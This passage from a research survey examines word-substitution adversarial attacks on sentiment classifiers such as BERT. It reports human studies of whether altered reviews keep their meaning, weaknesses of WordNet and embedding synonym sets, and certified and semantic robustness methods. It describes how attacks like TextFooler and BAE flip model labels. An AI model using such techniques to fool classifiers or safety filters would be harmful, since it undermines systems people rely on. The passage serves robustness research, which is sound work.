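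Nobody read and judged those texts in full. If bad replacements cluster in particular texts, more texts are free of them than the formula implies. Hauser and colleagues expect the formula to err in the opposite direction, because readers probably become stricter as changes accumulate. A bad replacement can also leave the opinion intact. In one favourable review, TextFooler replaced "ride" with "motorbike", which makes no sense but doesn't make the review negative.

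In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) again asked people to label the texts. They recruited 378 adults and tested nine attacks on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews in mixed order, and also guessed whether a computer had altered them. A smaller version of BERT had misclassified all the altered reviews. Participants gave the original label to 71.9 per cent of the altered reviews, compared with 88.8 per cent of the unaltered ones.

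The table shows six of the nine attacks. The last column gives separate ratings, from 1 to 4, by participants who saw both versions.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Original label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
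| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster version of the 2018 attack, so it is the closest check here on their certified word sets. The 4.6-point gap between FGA and unaltered reviews was not statistically significant. But the 378 participants each read only five altered reviews, spread over nine attacks. That gives about 210 answers per attack, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

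### Why the studies disagree

For the same attack on the same kind of review, Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3 per cent of human raters' answers matched the original label, while Morris and colleagues' judges tended to disagree that the changed reviews kept their meaning. Both results can be right, because a review can lose much of its content and still be a complaint. Sentiment classification only requires the opinion to stay the same, so the studies that asked people for a label are more relevant.

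Even small differences in how the question is worded affect judges' answers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had two judges rate each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, whatever the remaining words mean. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers even accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, so the researchers had to add a note explaining that it was not enough for both words to fit the same sentence.

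Readers also disagree with the official labels of unaltered reviews, about one time in nine in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Alzantot and colleagues reported no such baseline. Their volunteers agreed with the labels of altered reviews 92.3 per cent of the time, which may be close to how often they would have agreed on the originals.

Attacks also differ in how well they keep the meaning. A language model that fills the gap in "very ___ film" chooses words that fit the context, and "dull" fits as well as "amusing". Reviews altered by BAE aroused less suspicion than most, probably because the new words fit, but readers' labels for them were little better than guesses. The overall figure of 71.9 per cent averages such attacks with much more careful ones.

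WordNet has a different weakness. It lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the distinction. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under another. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used software rather than human judges to identify the sense of each word that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 AG News items. Of 26,600 replacements, about 20 per cent matched the sense in the sentence and 75 per cent belonged to a different one.

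They also examined counter-fitted vectors, which supply the substitution sets in several of the proofs described earlier. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, on average only 1.2 were WordNet synonyms in any sense, 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and about 27 were neither. WordNet is a strict standard, since readers may accept a near-synonym that it does not list. TextFooler draws on the same kind of neighbours, and readers still gave the original label to 86 per cent of the reviews it altered. Jia and colleagues use only the eight nearest neighbours and filter them by context.

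Automatic filters do not remove all the bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from antonyms well, scoring 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.63 at separating them from synonyms of the wrong sense. Similarity between whole sentences was worse at detecting reversed meanings, since replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

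The studies that judged whole reviews used altered texts that had already changed a classifier's label. A classifier that is usually right will tend to change its label when a substitution reverses the opinion in the review. If the classifier were perfect, every successful attack would reverse the opinion. Texts whose meaning has changed are therefore probably more common in these studies than in the full set of allowed changes. A certificate still has to cover such texts, however rare they are.

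### When acceptable swaps add up

Substitutes that are harmless one at a time can together reverse an opinion. An invented example is the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the music is lovely." Suppose we can approximate a reader's overall impression by adding points for each judgement, and the rule allows one substitute for each of three words.

| Original word | Points | Substitute | Points |
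|---|---|---|---|
| thin | −2 | feeble | −4 |
| superb | +5 | fine | +2 |
| lovely | +4 | nice | +1 |

The original review scores +7. After any one swap the total is at least +4, and after any two it is at least +1, so all these versions are still favourable. With all three swaps the total is −1, and the review becomes "The plot is feeble, but the acting is fine and the music is nice", which is faint praise for a film the reviewer did not much like.

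With an edit budget of two, the perturbation set contains seven versions, and "positive" is the right label for each. Without a budget, it also contains an eighth, for which "positive" is wrong. Certification requires the classifier to label every version "positive", so it can be certified only if it mislabels the eighth. A budget can therefore exclude versions whose meaning has changed, as well as keep the set small.

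When the only labels are positive and negative, a word swap that weakens a review's sentiment doesn't change the correct label unless it reverses the sentiment. On the five-step SST scale, one swap might change the correct label from "very positive" to "positive". *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes a study design that can detect this weakening, in which people rate the sentiment of original and altered reviews from 1 to 5 and the researchers measure the shift.

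TextFooler's similarity check also lets small changes build up. Hauser and colleagues found that it compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. When they made it compare with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 25.0 per cent on AG News and from 90.5 to 49.2 per cent on Yelp. Jia and colleagues fix each word's set of substitutes in advance, which prevents this build-up for single words but does not prevent the three swaps in the example.

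Dyrmishi and colleagues found that reviews with more replaced words were less clear and kept less of the original meaning, but the number of replacements had no detectable effect on how often readers gave the original label. Extra replacements seem to make a review less clear more often than they change the label readers give it, at least when no more than 40 per cent of the words change, the highest share in that study.

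### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

When the set of allowed texts includes some that deserve another label, robust accuracy counts some correct answers as errors. If the rule treats "hardly memorable" and "just memorable" as equivalent, a classifier that correctly tells them apart is marked wrong, as a perfect reader would be. Training on the worst case then teaches the classifier to ignore the difference, which may be one reason such training lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews.

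Rules for spelling errors can also allow edits that change the meaning. Replacing one letter turns "This film is not funny" into "This film is now funny", and a certificate for any single-character edit guarantees that both get the same label. Jones and colleagues' typo rule excludes this case because it keeps the first and last letters of each word fixed. A certificate for deleting any one word also covers deleting "not". These changes may not matter in a long review with plenty of other evidence, but a good classifier should change its label when they reverse the meaning of a five-word review, and so fail the test.

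A certificate for a set of changes that is too wide still holds for every legitimate rewording in the set. A set that is too narrow is harder to notice, because it produces high scores. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) describe a classifier that is robust on "the movie was good". It will handle "the film was nice", but the certificate does not cover "an enjoyable thriller", which shares no words with the original. They add that rare words and constructions make up a large part of ordinary language, so such cases are not unusual.

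Allowing more word edits does not ensure that the changes keep the meaning. Changing "the movie was good" to "an enjoyable thriller" takes four word edits, while changing it to "the movie was bad" takes one. Any set that allows every text within a fixed number of word edits therefore includes the opposite opinion if it includes the paraphrase. Limiting substitutions to listed synonyms can exclude "bad", but it still does not allow the paraphrase.

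### The case for semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose replacing word swaps with linguistic rules. A rule takes a text and generates others that show some feature of language, such as negation. From "the movie was good", their rule for simple negation produces "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label changes from positive to negative, so the classifier's prediction must change too. The perturbation sets in earlier sections cannot express this requirement because they all require the label to stay the same.

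The definition compares two performance scores, each running from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Let p be the classifier's score on the task and p′ its score on the texts that the rule generates. The classifier is semantically robust, with tolerance τ, if

E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E is the average over the generated texts. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, a classifier that averages 0.88 on negated sentences passes and one that averages 0.70 fails.

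Someone must check that the generated texts are real reviews and have the right labels. The theory uses an oracle for this, an imaginary judge that labels every film review correctly and rejects any other text. In practice, people write sentence templates or check the output of a language model. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used templates, SST-2 and a collection of linguistically difficult sentences. They report that classifiers robust to word swaps can fail on complex linguistic phenomena, and that semantic robustness can improve performance on them.

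The guarantee is weaker because it relies on an average over generated examples, so a classifier may pass while still mislabelling a version that an attacker could find. The rule can also generate ordinary word swaps, which makes the older property a special case, but the two requirements are the same only if the classifier must label every generated text correctly.

A defender of word-level proofs can reply that the narrow property is necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that labels "very funny film" positive and "very amusing movie" negative has mislabeled praise, however well it handles negation. Proving that a classifier has no such failures rules out one kind of error completely, and other tests can check for the rest.

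The reply is sound if the perturbation set contains only texts that keep the label. If the set also contains "just memorable" as a version of "hardly memorable", a good classifier no longer needs the property, because the best possible classifier would violate it. Judging by the human studies, the reply is therefore reasonably strong for carefully filtered synonyms and weak for words that a language model generates.

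### Regions built from whole sentences

Another way to include paraphrases is to verify a region around the embeddings of whole sentences. Casadio and colleagues study classifiers that receive one vector for each sentence, so two wordings of different lengths can have nearby vectors. The embedding gap remains a difficulty because nobody can tell which sentences such a region contains by looking at it.

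They judge a collection of regions by two measures. Verifiability is the percentage of regions in which a verifier proves that every vector gets the same label. Generalisability is how well the verified regions capture new sentences with the same meaning. They test this with automatically generated rewordings.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The classifier recognises the question whenever the two numbers in its vector differ by less than 1.5.

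| Region | Sentences inside | Largest difference | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| square around (2, 2), from 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| square around (2, 2), from 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 | no |
| thin rectangle along the diagonal | 3 | almost 0 | yes |

The small square is easy to verify but contains only the sentence at its centre. The large square contains all three sentences, but also the vector (1, 3), on which the classifier fails. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments with plain balls and cubes, where improving one measure worsened the other.

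The thin rectangle avoids the problem because its shape follows the embedded sentences. Casadio and colleagues build such regions by altering a sentence's characters, its words or the whole sentence, then embedding all the versions and enclosing the vectors. The convex hull would be the tightest shape with flat sides, but computing it is infeasible in many dimensions, so they use rectangular boxes and rotate them to fit more closely.

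These regions were more verifiable and more generalisable than plain balls. Casadio and colleagues compared volumes and attributed part of the gain to a better size and part to the more precise shape. Training networks on the worst vectors they could find inside the regions generally worked better than adding altered sentences to the training data or searching for bad vectors inside balls. Training with their strongest rewriting method, Polyjuice, made networks easier to verify however they drew the regions.

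This work used Marabou, a complete verifier. Marabou expresses the network as linear constraints, with two cases for each ReLU, and searches the region for a vector that the network mislabels. That vector may not correspond to any sentence, so even an exact result for the region can be misleading about how the classifier handles actual sentences.

A verified region can also contain sentences whose meaning differs from the original. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the new sentence's vector lies in the verified region, the classifier is proven to give it the wrong label. They call this an embedding error and introduce a measure of it to report alongside verifiability and generalisability.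 To improve the rewordings, they recommend combining human evaluation with automatic measures of similarity in meaning and wording.

With this certificate, only the sentences used to build a region are certain to be inside it, whereas the boxes of Jia and colleagues contain every permitted text by construction. For any other sentence, one has to compute its vector and check whether it is inside a verified region. If it is, the classifier is guaranteed to give the sentence that region's label, but whether the label is right still depends on the embedding.

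Casadio and colleagues used medical queries and questions about a chatbot's identity. Sentiment in reviews may be harder to handle. Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that common sentence embeddings place a text about as close to the original when words are replaced with antonyms as when they are replaced with synonyms. A region wide enough to contain the paraphrases of a favourable review could therefore easily contain unfavourable reviews too.
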